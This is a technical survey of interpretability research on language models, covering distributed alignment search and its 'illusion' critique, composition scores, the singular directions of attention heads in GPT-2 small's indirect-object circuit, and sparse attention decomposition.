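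Wu and colleagues prompted Alpaca to say yes if an amount of money lay between two given prices, and no otherwise. They kept the two prices $2.50 to $7.50 apart, because the model made too many errors outside this range. Within it, Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly, so they could not use the model's ordinary accuracy to distinguish them.

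| Hypothesised variable | Highest interchange accuracy | Random rotation, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 90% | 50% |
| Two variables: above the lower price, and below the upper price | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint between the prices | 70% | 60% |
| The price range as a single item | 72% | 60% |

Suppose the range is $3 to $7, the base amount is $2 and the source amount is $5. The model would normally reject $2. If the patch replaces only the result of the lower-price check with the result for $5, the algorithm predicts that the model will say yes, because $2 is below the upper price. The lower-price hypothesis predicted the model's answers after such patches more often than Alpaca answered ordinary prompts correctly, because some patches gave the model a better internal state than the one it had computed itself.

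Each score is the highest over seven layers, many tokens and three training runs, so selection may have raised it a little. One comparison avoids this problem by using only layer 10 and a single token. There, the two-variable hypothesis scored 83% with the learned rotation and 53% with a random one. The subspace had little effect at the next four tokens, then a strong effect at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

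The learned rotation also transferred to new prompts. Wu and colleagues trained it on the range $5.49 to $8.49 and applied it unchanged to $2.51 to $5.51, where it scored 95%, compared with 94% on the original range. It scored 83% both when they put unrelated text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". On prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, it still scored 71%, which suggests that the model runs the same checks but narrowly misses the right answer.

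### A direction that works although the network does not use it

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that a learned patch can change the answer in the right way even if the network normally makes no use of the direction. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its hidden vector and output are

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

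The third coordinate carries the number. The first has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Patching either the first or the second alone does not change the output.

Now patch along a direction that combines the two, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, with $x$ as the base and $x'$ as the source. The components along $v$ are $x/\sqrt{2}$ and $x'/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(x'-x)/2$ to each of the first two coordinates:

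$$h_{\text{new}} = \left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right), \qquad y_{\text{new}} = 2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$$

If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the patch changes the hidden vector to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 5. The coordinate that carries the number still holds 1, although the patch appears to have replaced it. The patch took the difference between the inputs from the first coordinate and used it to change the second, which is always zero in normal use.

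Transformer MLP layers have many hidden directions that do not affect the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP expands 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden activations and then uses an output matrix to compress them to 768 again, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect. Activations along some of these directions still vary between inputs, so an optimiser can combine them with directions that do affect the output.

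Makelov and colleagues tested this on the IOI task, looking for the signal to the name-mover heads that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. Both locations lie between the inhibition heads and the name-mover heads, but earlier work on the circuit had found no significant role for this MLP.

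They measured how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names the patch removed, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. Removing 100% would give the two names equal logits. They also split each direction into a part that later computation can read and a part it cannot. In the residual stream, "readable" means readable by the three name-mover heads, because every direction there can affect at least one later component.

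| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Model switches name |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing everything in the MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, but replacing one direction there removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared without the part of the direction that the rest of the model cannot read. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its own unreadable part.

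The problem persisted with more dimensions. Patching a 100-dimensional MLP subspace removed 62% of the logit difference, but only 17% when Makelov and colleagues patched the readable and unreadable parts of its directions separately. They also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. This removed even more of the logit difference than the original direction did. So the effect does not require the MLP's learned weights, and the MLP's position in the network may be enough to produce it.

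Makelov and colleagues therefore expect the same illusion in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. Two properties of these layers are enough for an optimiser to produce it. The hidden activations will vary with the signal that the residual stream carries into the MLP, and the output matrix can write to almost any direction, including the one that the later component reads.

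They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. For 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they trained one MLP direction per pair to replace one answer with the other. The patches often succeeded, but replacing the whole MLP activation, or only the readable part of the direction, had almost no effect. They also showed that these patches closely resemble a kind of permanent edit to MLP weights that researchers use to change stored facts, which may explain why those edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

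### What the reply changed

The developers of DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They objected to the word "illusion" and argued that these patches reveal facts about the geometry of a network's representations. Representations of natural inputs vary along many directions that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction will usually have a component that those layers ignore. If removing that component weakens the patch's effect, this does little to show that the direction is wrong.

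Their example is the third coordinate of the three-coordinate network, which both sides accept as correct. Its readable part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With inputs 1 and 5, patching along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction seems to fail the test. However, this calculation leaves the vector at its length of about 0.45, while a subspace patch uses a vector of length one, which gives an output of 5. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because this network reads only the direction (0, 2, 1), and the readable part of any direction it can read at all lies along that line. The test therefore cannot distinguish correct directions from illusory ones in this network. It can in GPT-2 small, because the MLP's output matrix reads 768 directions.

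The network is also ambiguous because, as Makelov and colleagues point out, a suitable rotation of the axes makes $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ the axis that carries the number and makes the other two the disconnected and dormant ones. In a transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, so the charge of illusion depends on treating components as meaningful units. The MLP could also contain two opposing signals that normally cancel, with the patch changing only one. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because the effect also appears with random weights.

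Wu and colleagues' practical objections were stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would have counted as finding nothing. A patch can remove part of a logit difference without changing any answers. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference roughly halves. They also rejected the factual-recall design because it trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction can pass that test just by producing the source's answer.

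When they reran the IOI experiment, they got almost the same numbers, with 70% interchange accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They also traced where the signal came from. The score was 11% before layer 8, 48% for that layer's attention output and 69% after the layer. However, no single head in layer 8 scored above 0%, and heads 8.6 and 8.10 together scored below 20%.

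These results also show a weakness of interchange accuracy. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 belong to the IOI circuit, but a component that supplies only part of a signal may never change the final answer on its own. A low score therefore does not prove that a component plays no part, which is why Makelov and colleagues preferred to measure logits. The better evidence against the MLP's involvement is that patching all of it had no useful effect.

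The main problem remained after this reply. A larger training set would prevent a direction from fitting only one pair of facts, but Makelov and colleagues had already tested their IOI direction on new names and sentence patterns, and it still depended on the unreadable part. A successful learned patch shows that changing a direction can control the answer, but showing that the network uses that direction takes further evidence, which exists for the residual stream but not for the MLP.

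### Why the search needs limits

DAS allows only rotations, which are linear. A more flexible map could find variables that the network stores nonlinearly. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under their assumptions, an unrestricted map can perfectly align any network that solves a task with any algorithm that solves it. A perfect alignment found with such a map is therefore not evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

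The two most important assumptions are that no two inputs produce the same hidden vector and that each layer has, for every possible output, a hidden vector that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from its hidden vector and replace that vector with one that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. The network only passes on an answer that the map has computed. The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, as pieces of text can, and that the network has enough neurons at each stage to match the steps of the algorithm.

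Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, but used a small reversible neural network instead of a rotation. They applied it to Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. For the IOI task, the variable was the order of the names. The map reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On the 410-million-parameter model, which starts to learn the task at about training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every step.

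With rotations, by contrast, scores rose roughly in line with the model's ability and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. They still sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so a linear map may also learn part of the task. Restricting the search to linear maps makes accidental success less likely, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow.

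The proof does not establish whether a map will work on unseen inputs. The map for the IOI task worked well on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the training and test sentences used different names. A transfer test is therefore much more informative when it changes the parts of the input a map could rely on.

### How many dimensions a variable needs

Each variable in the table below has only two values, so it could in principle fit into a single dimension, but the subspaces researchers used were often much larger.

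| Variable | Where | Dimensions per variable | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which name came first (IOI) | GPT-2 small, residual stream | 1 of 768 | 75% |
| Which name came first (IOI) | GPT-2 small, residual stream | 100 of 768 | 89% |
| Word relation and negation | BERT, layer 9 | 64 of 768 | 96% |
| Word relation and negation | BERT, layer 9 | 256 of 768 | 100% |
| Whether an amount passes a price check | Alpaca 7B | about 200 to 400 of 4,096 | up to 90% |

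Researchers set most of these sizes by hand, and a larger subspace can include directions that contribute little or nothing, so the sizes do not measure how much space the network uses. In the IOI case, 99 further dimensions added 14 percentage points. Boundless DAS does learn the size, and in its successful runs each variable's subspace shrank to 5 to 10% of Alpaca's residual stream without losing accuracy. That is still hundreds of dimensions for a yes-or-no variable, and the method does not identify which of them matter individually. The success rates are not directly comparable, because a yes-or-no answer can be right by chance half the time, while a random patch in the IOI task would almost never make the model switch names.

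### Control tests for learned subspaces

A network with random weights is a useful control because it has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not beat chance on small random networks, but its scores rose as the hidden layer became much larger than the 16-dimensional input. With more random directions to choose from, the optimiser could find some that happened to control the output. In a random version of LLaMA-7B, Boundless DAS scored up to 69% on the price task, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. It could also find directions that made the model produce "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". These directions scored 0% on every transfer test that the Alpaca subspace had passed, and 0% on a second random model.

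The variety of the training examples matters too. When Makelov and colleagues trained IOI directions on only two names and one sentence pattern, the directions did much better on those examples than on new ones. They had small effects in layers that carry no name-order signal, but these effects never matched the ones around layer 8.

Another control is to require a full answer from the model instead of a yes or no. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) applied Boundless DAS to the carry digit in addition, using Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. In 2345 + 1423, no carry enters the tens column. A swap that makes the model act as though one did should raise the tens digit from 6 to 7 and leave the other digits unchanged, giving 3778 instead of 3768. Dalton counted a swap as successful only if the model produced the complete predicted answer.

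By this standard the method mostly failed. On 64 held-out pairs of problems, the swap produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) at an early training checkpoint and eight pairs (12.5%) in the final model. Patching whole activations for eight tokens at layer 27 never succeeded. Simple probes could decode the carry at all the layers tested, but steering along the probes' directions also failed to control it.

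Dalton's result leaves open whether the model has a carry variable. The search may have used the wrong layer or tokens, the model may spread the carry over many places or store it nonlinearly, or it may add numbers by some other procedure. But the test could distinguish controlling a carry from merely disturbing the answer, whereas checking only whether the tens digit changed would have counted many failures as successes.

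The best control for the IOI direction came from the name-mover heads, which use the signal. Makelov and colleagues calculated, without training on the model's answers, which direction in the residual stream most strongly shifts these heads' attention from one name to the other. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one DAS had learned, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions, and patching it changed the model's answer in 45% of cases. They also found that, along the learned direction, only the inhibition heads' output depended on the order of the names. The learned direction therefore matches both what the earlier heads write and what the later heads read, which is much stronger evidence that the model uses it than the effect of the patch alone.

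## One-dimensional channels between heads in GPT-2 small

The candidate directions are the singular directions of the heads' weights, which can be computed without any training. In GPT-2 small, Merullo and colleagues identified which of a head's 64 writing directions a later head reads, and found that one direction per head carries much of the inhibition signal.

### Reading singular directions as words

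Beren Millidge and Sid Black, of the AI safety company Conjecture, had already looked for meaning in the singular directions of individual matrices. In *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable* (2022), they multiplied singular directions of OV and MLP matrices by the unembedding matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, then listed the highest-scoring tokens for each direction. In head 22.10 of the larger GPT-2 medium, different directions produced words about writing, recording, newspapers and social media. Millidge and Black judged 70 to 80% of the top 50 directions in the later layers to be readable in this way, and found no such themes in random matrices.

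They also deleted individual directions from the weights. Deleting a "fire" direction from head 22.3 made the model less likely to say "fire" on a prompt that called for it, and deleting an "ice" direction from the same head made it more likely. A single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many layers do similar work.

Readers disagreed about how much the word lists prove. One commenter compared them with latent semantic analysis, a search technique that applies the same decomposition to a table of word counts for each document. Latent semantic analysis also produces readable dimensions, even though the table does no language processing. A readable direction may therefore reflect only which words often appear together.

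Another commenter pointed out that two singular directions with nearly equal singular values are unstable, because a tiny change in the weights can mix them. Millidge and Black replied that the values in their example were far enough apart, and replaced a plot that had suggested otherwise. They also conceded that their method could not rule out the network using combinations of several singular directions.

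The method never worked on QK matrices. Millidge and Black suspected that attention often depends on grammar or position, which a list of words would not reveal. A later paper, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026), continues with the MLP weights and proposes using their singular directions instead of training sparse autoencoders, which takes more compute.

### The composition score

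A word list describes one matrix at a time. To measure whether one head can pass information to another, Elhage and colleagues had introduced the composition score in 2021. An earlier head can affect a later one in three ways, depending on which of the later head's inputs it changes:

- Query composition changes what the destination token looks for.
- Key composition changes which source tokens match.
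- Value composition changes what the later head copies.

For query composition, the score multiplies the earlier head's OV matrix by the later head's QK matrix:

$$C = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^\top W_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ measures the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is zero if everything the earlier head writes is at right angles to everything the later head's queries read, and it never exceeds 1.

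The score worked on very small models, but Merullo and colleagues found it mostly noise in GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads that researchers knew to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The singular directions help explain why. Suppose the OV matrix writes along directions $a_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$, and the QK matrix reads the destination along directions $u_m$ with strengths $s_m$. Then

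$$\lVert W_{QK}^\top W_{OV} \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{64}\sum_{m=1}^{64} \sigma_k^2\, s_m^2\,(a_k \cdot u_m)^2$$

This sum has 4,096 terms, one for each pair of writing and reading directions. A message that travels along a single pair contributes only one term, so the other 4,095 can make it hard to detect.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, add that the squared strengths let a few strong directions dominate the score, whether or not those directions matter for communication. Rewriting the weights in a form that leaves the model's output unchanged also changes the score. They propose a measure that depends only on how much the two 64-dimensional subspaces overlap.

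To compare the measures, they ranked pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and checked how well each ranking picked out the 36 of 144 heads with known roles in the IOI circuit. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.25. For query composition, the composition score got 0.227 and the new measure 0.446. The new measure is better at finding which heads communicate, but it compares whole subspaces, so it doesn't identify the direction they use.

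### One part of a head at a time

Merullo and colleagues kept the composition score but computed it separately for each of the 64 rank-one parts of a head's OV matrix. Head 8.6, for example, has parts 8.6.0 to 8.6.63, numbered from strongest to weakest.

Splitting the head removes much of the noise because the whole head's squared score is a weighted average of the parts' squared scores:

$$C^2 = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2\, C_k^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

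Averaging over a head's parts hides a single outlier. A random direction in 768 dimensions would score about 0.036. If a head had 64 equally strong parts, and 63 scored 0.036 while one scored 0.3, the whole head would score only 0.052, even though that one part scored about eight times the background.

In the real weights, part 8.6.2 scored much higher with name-mover head 9.9 than any of the other 63 parts of head 8.6, at five standard deviations above their average. If the scores followed a bell curve, the largest of 64 would usually be two to three standard deviations above the average. In each of the other inhibition heads, one part also scored much higher than the rest.

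Value composition showed a similar pattern. The duplicate-token head 3.0 passes its signal to inhibition head 7.9, and two parts, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, scored far above the rest. On long sequences of random tokens, these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

Starting from part 7.9.6, Merullo and colleagues could also pick out much of the rest of the IOI circuit from the weights alone. But they judged this by eye and already knew which heads to expect.

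### Deleting and scaling the inhibition parts

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the model uses these parts by measuring the attention of head 9.9 at the end of IOI prompts. Their inhibition score is the head's attention weight on the right name minus its weight on the first mention of the repeated name. The score ranges from 1, when all the attention is on the right name, to −1, when it is all on the first mention of the repeated name.

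They deleted a part by setting its singular value to zero, rebuilding the head's weights and running the model.

| Change to the weights | Effect on the inhibition score |
|---|---|
| Delete the highest-scoring part of one inhibition head | falls by 7 to 14% in general, but little for head 7.3 |
| Keep only the highest-scoring part of each inhibition head | falls from about 0.7 to 0.3 |
| Keep only the strongest part (number 0) of each inhibition head | falls to 0.04 |

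A drop of 7 to 14% is small, but each deletion removed only one of a head's 64 parts and left the other inhibition heads intact. The second test is more informative, because a few directions preserved over 40% of the effect. The heads' strongest write directions preserved almost none of it, so a large singular value does not reliably indicate that a direction matters for this task.

Merullo and colleagues then investigated what the signal means by replacing the output of an inhibition head with a multiple of one part's writing direction. They tried many multipliers on 200 prompts, half of which mentioned the right name first and half the repeated name first.

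Part 8.10.1 made head 9.9 avoid the first name at one end of the scale and the second name at the other. Lowering the multiplier therefore helped on half of the prompts and hurt on the other half. The replacement vector came entirely from the weights and contained nothing about "Mary" or "John", so the direction must encode position. This agrees with the earlier finding that position has a greater effect than identity, though other parts may still carry a weaker identity signal. Random heads and parts with other functions did not switch the avoided name in this way.

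Changing where one head attends does not necessarily change the model's answer, so Merullo and colleagues also patched the inhibition directions between prompts that differed only slightly. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference and switched the model's answer in 35% of cases. The direction that Makelov and colleagues had calculated from the name-mover heads' attention did somewhat better, removing 111.5% of the logit difference and switching the answer in 45.1% of cases. Merullo and colleagues also compared their result with Makelov and colleagues' patch of a whole MLP layer, but this is a weak baseline because nobody expected that patch to work.

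The danger that Makelov and colleagues identified is smaller here than with a learned direction, because each direction is one along which the head's weights write. No optimiser searched for a vector that would change the answer, so none could have combined a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

The same pattern appears in Pythia-160m. Merullo and colleagues found that an inhibition head, 6.6, affects a mover head, 9.5, and that one part of the inhibition head, 6.6.2, carries most of the signal. Adding this part from the finished model to earlier training checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

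### The Laundry List task

In ordinary web text, the inhibition heads are most active in lists. When the model is about to continue "serotonin, dopamine, and", these heads attend to the items already mentioned. Merullo and colleagues designed the Laundry List task to test whether the same directions work with more than two candidates. Each prompt names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one in shuffled order, and the model must supply the missing one. The task has 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small becomes less accurate as the list grows and tends to choose the last object whether or not it is right.

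Scaling one part could now reliably direct head 9.9 only to the first or last object. They therefore varied three parts together, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They tried 21 multipliers from −100 to 100 for each part, giving 9,261 combinations, and ran all the prompts of a given length with each combination.

The combinations formed an orderly map of which object head 9.9 attended to most. The first and last objects each had a region of this three-dimensional space, and each object in between had its own wedge. The wedges became narrower as the lists got longer, and began to break into fragments at around nine or ten objects.

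To test whether this space affects the answers, Merullo and colleagues set the three parts to a point in the region for the right object. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unmodified model's accuracy with four. They report that the gain often exceeded 20 percentage points, though it shrank for long lists.

The intervention is a test of control. It isn't a practical way to improve the model, because the researchers used the correct answer's position to choose the point. It shows that the model can retrieve many objects it would otherwise miss when the signal is in the right place.

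Crowding explains only some of the errors. With three objects the regions were large and tidy, yet the unmodified model still failed 36% of the time. Merullo and colleagues think the model is also poor at moving to the right region by itself. The broad sweep of multipliers adds some uncertainty, since it may include values the heads never produce on ordinary text.

### Connections that the score misses or misjudges

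Merullo and colleagues found no comparable outlier for key composition. They tested induction head 5.5, which continues repeated patterns by attending to "B" after "A B … A". It depends on an earlier head, 4.11, which marks each token with the one before it. No single part of head 4.11 stood out in its score with head 5.5. Yamagiwa and colleagues, however, found a large overlap between what head 4.11 writes and what the keys of induction heads read. One number can record whether a name came first or second, but identifying the previous token among some 50,000 possibilities probably takes more, so this information may need many directions.

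Rotary position encoding is another obstacle, because a head that uses it has no single fixed QK matrix. Merullo and colleagues could not calculate query or key composition for such models, but they suggested comparing an earlier head's output with the query or key weights separately. Yamagiwa and colleagues later did this for Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, using whole subspaces.

A high score shows that two heads can communicate, but not when they do or what information they pass. Part 8.3.0 had the highest score for head 9.9 of any part in GPT-2 small, but it had no known role in the IOI circuit, and deleting it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 appears to attend to earlier words that would fit the current sentence. After "I am reading the", it gave an earlier noun such as "book" about 35% of its attention, compared with about 5% for nouns that did not suit the verb. Adding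 the direction of part 8.3.0, multiplied by −1,000, raised head 9.9's attention to the word that head 8.3 had attended to from 9% to only 12% on average, and the effect was inconsistent.

Splitting each head separately may also divide a computation that several heads share. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) broke a model's value and output weights into learned parts without treating each head as a separate unit. Many parts had specialised meanings but were spread over several heads. This suggests, but does not prove, that heads perform some attention computations jointly.

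Merullo and colleagues also relied on an unusually well-studied circuit, so they knew which heads communicated, and they chose one or two parts of each by hand. Franco and Crovella object that this leaves no general rule for choosing parts. They also object that a score calculated only from weights gives the same ranking for every prompt, whereas they found that the relevant singular directions change with the input.

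## Splitting attention scores into singular directions

Franco and Crovella use sparse attention decomposition to find the singular directions that matter on a particular input. The method splits the attention score for one head, one pair of tokens and one prompt at a time. In GPT-2 small, a few of the 64 directions usually supply most of the score. Franco and Crovella learned of the work by Merullo and colleagues only after completing their own.

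### The score as a sum of 64 terms

In GPT-2, the query and key biases, $b_Q$ and $b_K$, add three terms to the score. Franco and Crovella gather all four terms into a single matrix product. They append a 1 to each token's vector, which gives $\tilde{x} = (x, 1)$ with 769 numbers, and add a row and a column to the QK matrix:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \tilde{x}_i^\top\, \tilde{W}\, \tilde{x}_j, \qquad \tilde{W} = \begin{bmatrix} W_Q W_K^\top & W_Q b_K \\ b_Q^\top W_K^\top & b_Q^\top b_K \end{bmatrix}$$

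The enlarged matrix gives the same score as adding the biases to the query and key directly. For example, a head whose tokens are single numbers might have query weight 2, query bias 1, key weight 3 and key bias −1. For a destination token of 2 and a source token of 1, the query is 5, the key is 2 and the score is 10. The enlarged matrix has rows (6, −2) and (3, −1), and multiplying it by (2, 1) on the left and (1, 1) on the right gives 12 − 4 + 3 − 1, which is also 10.

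The extra row and column do not raise the rank, because $\tilde{W}$ is still the product of a matrix with 64 columns and a matrix with 64 rows. The score is therefore still a sum of at most 64 terms:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} t_k, \qquad t_k = s_k\,(\tilde{x}_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot \tilde{x}_j)$$

The weights fix the strengths $s_k$, but the terms $t_k$ change with the tokens. A term is positive when the destination's component along $u_k$ and the source's component along $v_k$ have the same sign, and negative when the signs differ. On one IOI prompt, inhibition head 8.6 gave a pair of tokens a score of 28.1 and an attention weight of about 83%. About six of the 64 terms accounted for nearly all of that score. Franco and Crovella point out that this happens because of how the two token vectors line up with the singular directions, not because the matrix has only a few sizeable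 singular values.

### Separating signal from noise

Franco and Crovella define the noise as the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, and the signal as the remaining terms. To find the noise terms, one can sort all the terms from most negative to most positive and add them in that order, stopping just before the total rises above zero.

Suppose a score has six terms: 12, 7, 1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1.5. Adding them from the most negative up gives running totals of −1.5, −2.5, −2 and −0.5. Adding 7 would bring the total above zero, to 6.5, so the four smallest terms are noise, and 12 and 7 are the signal. The signal adds up to 19, and the true score is 18.5.

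For a positive score, the signal is never less than the true value, because the discarded terms sum to zero or less. It exceeds the true value by less than the smallest term kept, since otherwise that term would have been discarded as noise too.

The rule's weakness is that whether a term counts as signal depends on the other terms as well as on its own size. For example, if a score consists of 12, 7 and twenty terms of 0.5, no set of these sums to zero or less, so all 22 count as signal. Adding a single term of −10 exactly cancels the twenty small terms, leaving only 12 and 7 as signal. Franco and Crovella say their rule may be too permissive, and suggest that a better one could consider which directions a head uses repeatedly.

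The −10 in this example also counts as noise, although it is larger in magnitude than the 7. Real heads do have a few strongly negative terms, and Franco and Crovella observed that these help determine when a head does *not* attend to a token. Their method follows only the positive terms, so it cannot explain how one head reduces another's attention to a token.

### How many directions a head uses

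Franco and Crovella applied the rule to 256 IOI prompts, built from 15 sentence templates and 106 names. They examined a head only when it was what they call firing, meaning that it put more than half of its attention on one source token. They left out the attention sink on the first token.

The signal usually contained 20 directions or fewer, and often only two or three. The number varied with what the head does:

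| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Directions in the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | attends to the previous token | mainly one |
| 8.6 | inhibition | about six, largely the same ones on every prompt |
| 9.9 | name-mover | more than for head 8.6, but with a recurring core |
| 3.0 | attends to an earlier copy of the same token | many, spread widely |

Head 3.0 needs many directions because it checks whether two tokens are identical. Any token in the vocabulary can match, so the head has to compare the two vectors along most of the directions it can read. Head 4.11 only has to detect that one token comes directly before another, and Franco and Crovella suggest that a single direction is enough for that. This applies only to where head 4.11 attends, and what it then copies probably needs many directions.

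When the same four heads were not firing, a small, consistent, but entirely different set of directions dominated their scores.

The IOI prompts all follow the same few patterns, so Franco and Crovella repeated the count on ordinary text, using the first 21 tokens of 256 entries in The Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The signal again used far fewer than 64 directions, which suggests that the IOI templates did not cause the low counts.

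Low counts alone are weak evidence that the singular directions are special. If the 64 terms were random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and their sum were one standard deviation above zero, the largest four or five terms would match the whole sum. The recurrence of the same six directions in head 8.6 is more convincing, but similar prompts would produce similar terms in any set of axes. The most direct control is to rotate the singular directions at random and split the scores again. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) did this in Pythia-160M, and the sparsity disappeared. They argued that training aligns singular directions with the features a head detects.

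Franco and Crovella also examined what the directions might represent in name-mover head 9.9. They collected the 12 singular directions that appeared in at least 100 firings, then measured how much of each token's vector, at the input to layer 9, lay in the subspace that the head reads from source tokens. The share was clearly larger for names than for other words. This fits the head's role of finding names to copy, although the check covered only words from the IOI prompts.

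### Tracing a signal back to its writers

Knowing which directions a head reads makes it possible to ask which earlier heads wrote along them. Franco and Crovella call this singular vector tracing. For an earlier head $h$ that adds the output $o_h$ to the destination token, they calculate a contribution

$$c_h = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{s_k}\,(u_k \cdot o_h)$$

where $S$ is the set of signal directions. For the source token, they use $v_k$ and the output that the head added there. The square root divides each direction's strength equally between the two tokens. Flipping the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves a term unchanged, so they orient each $u_k$ to give the destination token a positive component along it. A positive contribution then pushes the score up.

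A trace proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model once on a prompt, and choose a head and a pair of tokens on which it fires.
2. Split the score and keep the signal directions.
3. Calculate the contribution of every earlier head, separately for the destination and the source token.
4. For each of the two tokens, keep the smallest set of heads that together supply at least 70% of all contributions.
5. For each head kept, check whether it also fires from the token it wrote to. If it does, repeat from step 2 with that head.

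For example, if five heads contribute 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, step 4 would keep only the first two, which supply 80% of the total. The procedure doesn't alter the model's activations, so later heads have nothing to compensate for. It also doesn't need a comparison prompt.

Restricting the projection to the signal directions greatly changes which heads appear to contribute. Franco and Crovella compared projections with and without this restriction for name-mover heads 9.9 and 10.0 at the last token, where earlier work had found that the inhibition heads influence them. With all 64 directions, many earlier heads seemed to contribute and the inhibition heads did not stand out. With only the signal directions, most heads in the middle layers dropped out, and head 8.6 stood out for both name-movers. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 also became visible for head 9.9. A complete trace with all 64 directions missed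 most of the known circuit and almost all the contributions to source tokens.

The contribution only estimates how much a head changed the score. For a head writing at the destination token, the exact change depends on how strongly the source token matches each direction, which the formula ignores. Suppose two directions both have strength 4, and the source token has a component of 5 along the first and 1 along the second. A head that writes 1 along the first direction raises the score by 20, while a head that writes 1 along the second raises it by 4. The formula gives both heads a contribution of 2. The 70% rule could therefore drop a head that raises the score more than one it keeps.

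The trace also covers only attention heads. The vector that enters layer 9 is the sum of 118 outputs: 108 from heads, nine from MLP layers and one from the embedding. The method ignores the MLP and embedding outputs, so "70%" means 70% of what the heads supply. An MLP layer could write most of a signal without appearing in the trace, and if an MLP transforms a signal between two heads, the trace can't follow it. Franco and Crovella describe including MLPs as an important extension.

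The firing threshold also leaves gaps in the trace. A head that divides its attention equally between two names never fires, so it can appear in the trace as a sender, but the method can't trace what controls its attention. Franco and Crovella say that such heads could in principle be traced, although likely causes would be harder to identify.

### The trace of the IOI task

Franco and Crovella traced all 256 prompts from the three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and merged the results into one graph, dropping connections that occurred fewer than 65 times. The graph broadly matches the circuit Wang and colleagues had found by path patching, both in which heads communicate and in the tokens through which they do so.

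The trace also contains details that the earlier circuit lacks. Head 2.8 attends to the verb, such as "gave", and feeds both the previous-token head 4.11 and the inhibition head 8.6. Head 4.3, also active, links the final preposition to the word before it. Heads in very early layers add information to the correct name that the name-movers later use to find it. In layers 7 to 10, inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 connect to the three name-movers through a network of alternative routes. Wang and colleagues had proposed that such redundancy exists, and the trace shows which heads are involved.

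For a numerical comparison, Franco and Crovella kept only connections that occurred more than 170 times, which left 21 heads. Eleven of them belong to the earlier circuit, a precision of 0.52. The trace works backwards from the name-movers, so only 16 of the circuit's 26 heads could have appeared. The recall is therefore 11 out of 16, or 0.69.

The 16 heads include the three from which the trace started. If all three are among the 11 matches, the method found eight of the 13 heads that it had to discover. An unmatched head is not necessarily an error, because the earlier circuit is known to be incomplete. Head 2.8, for example, is absent from that circuit, but ablating its outgoing connections changed the model's performance.

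### Ablating and boosting connections

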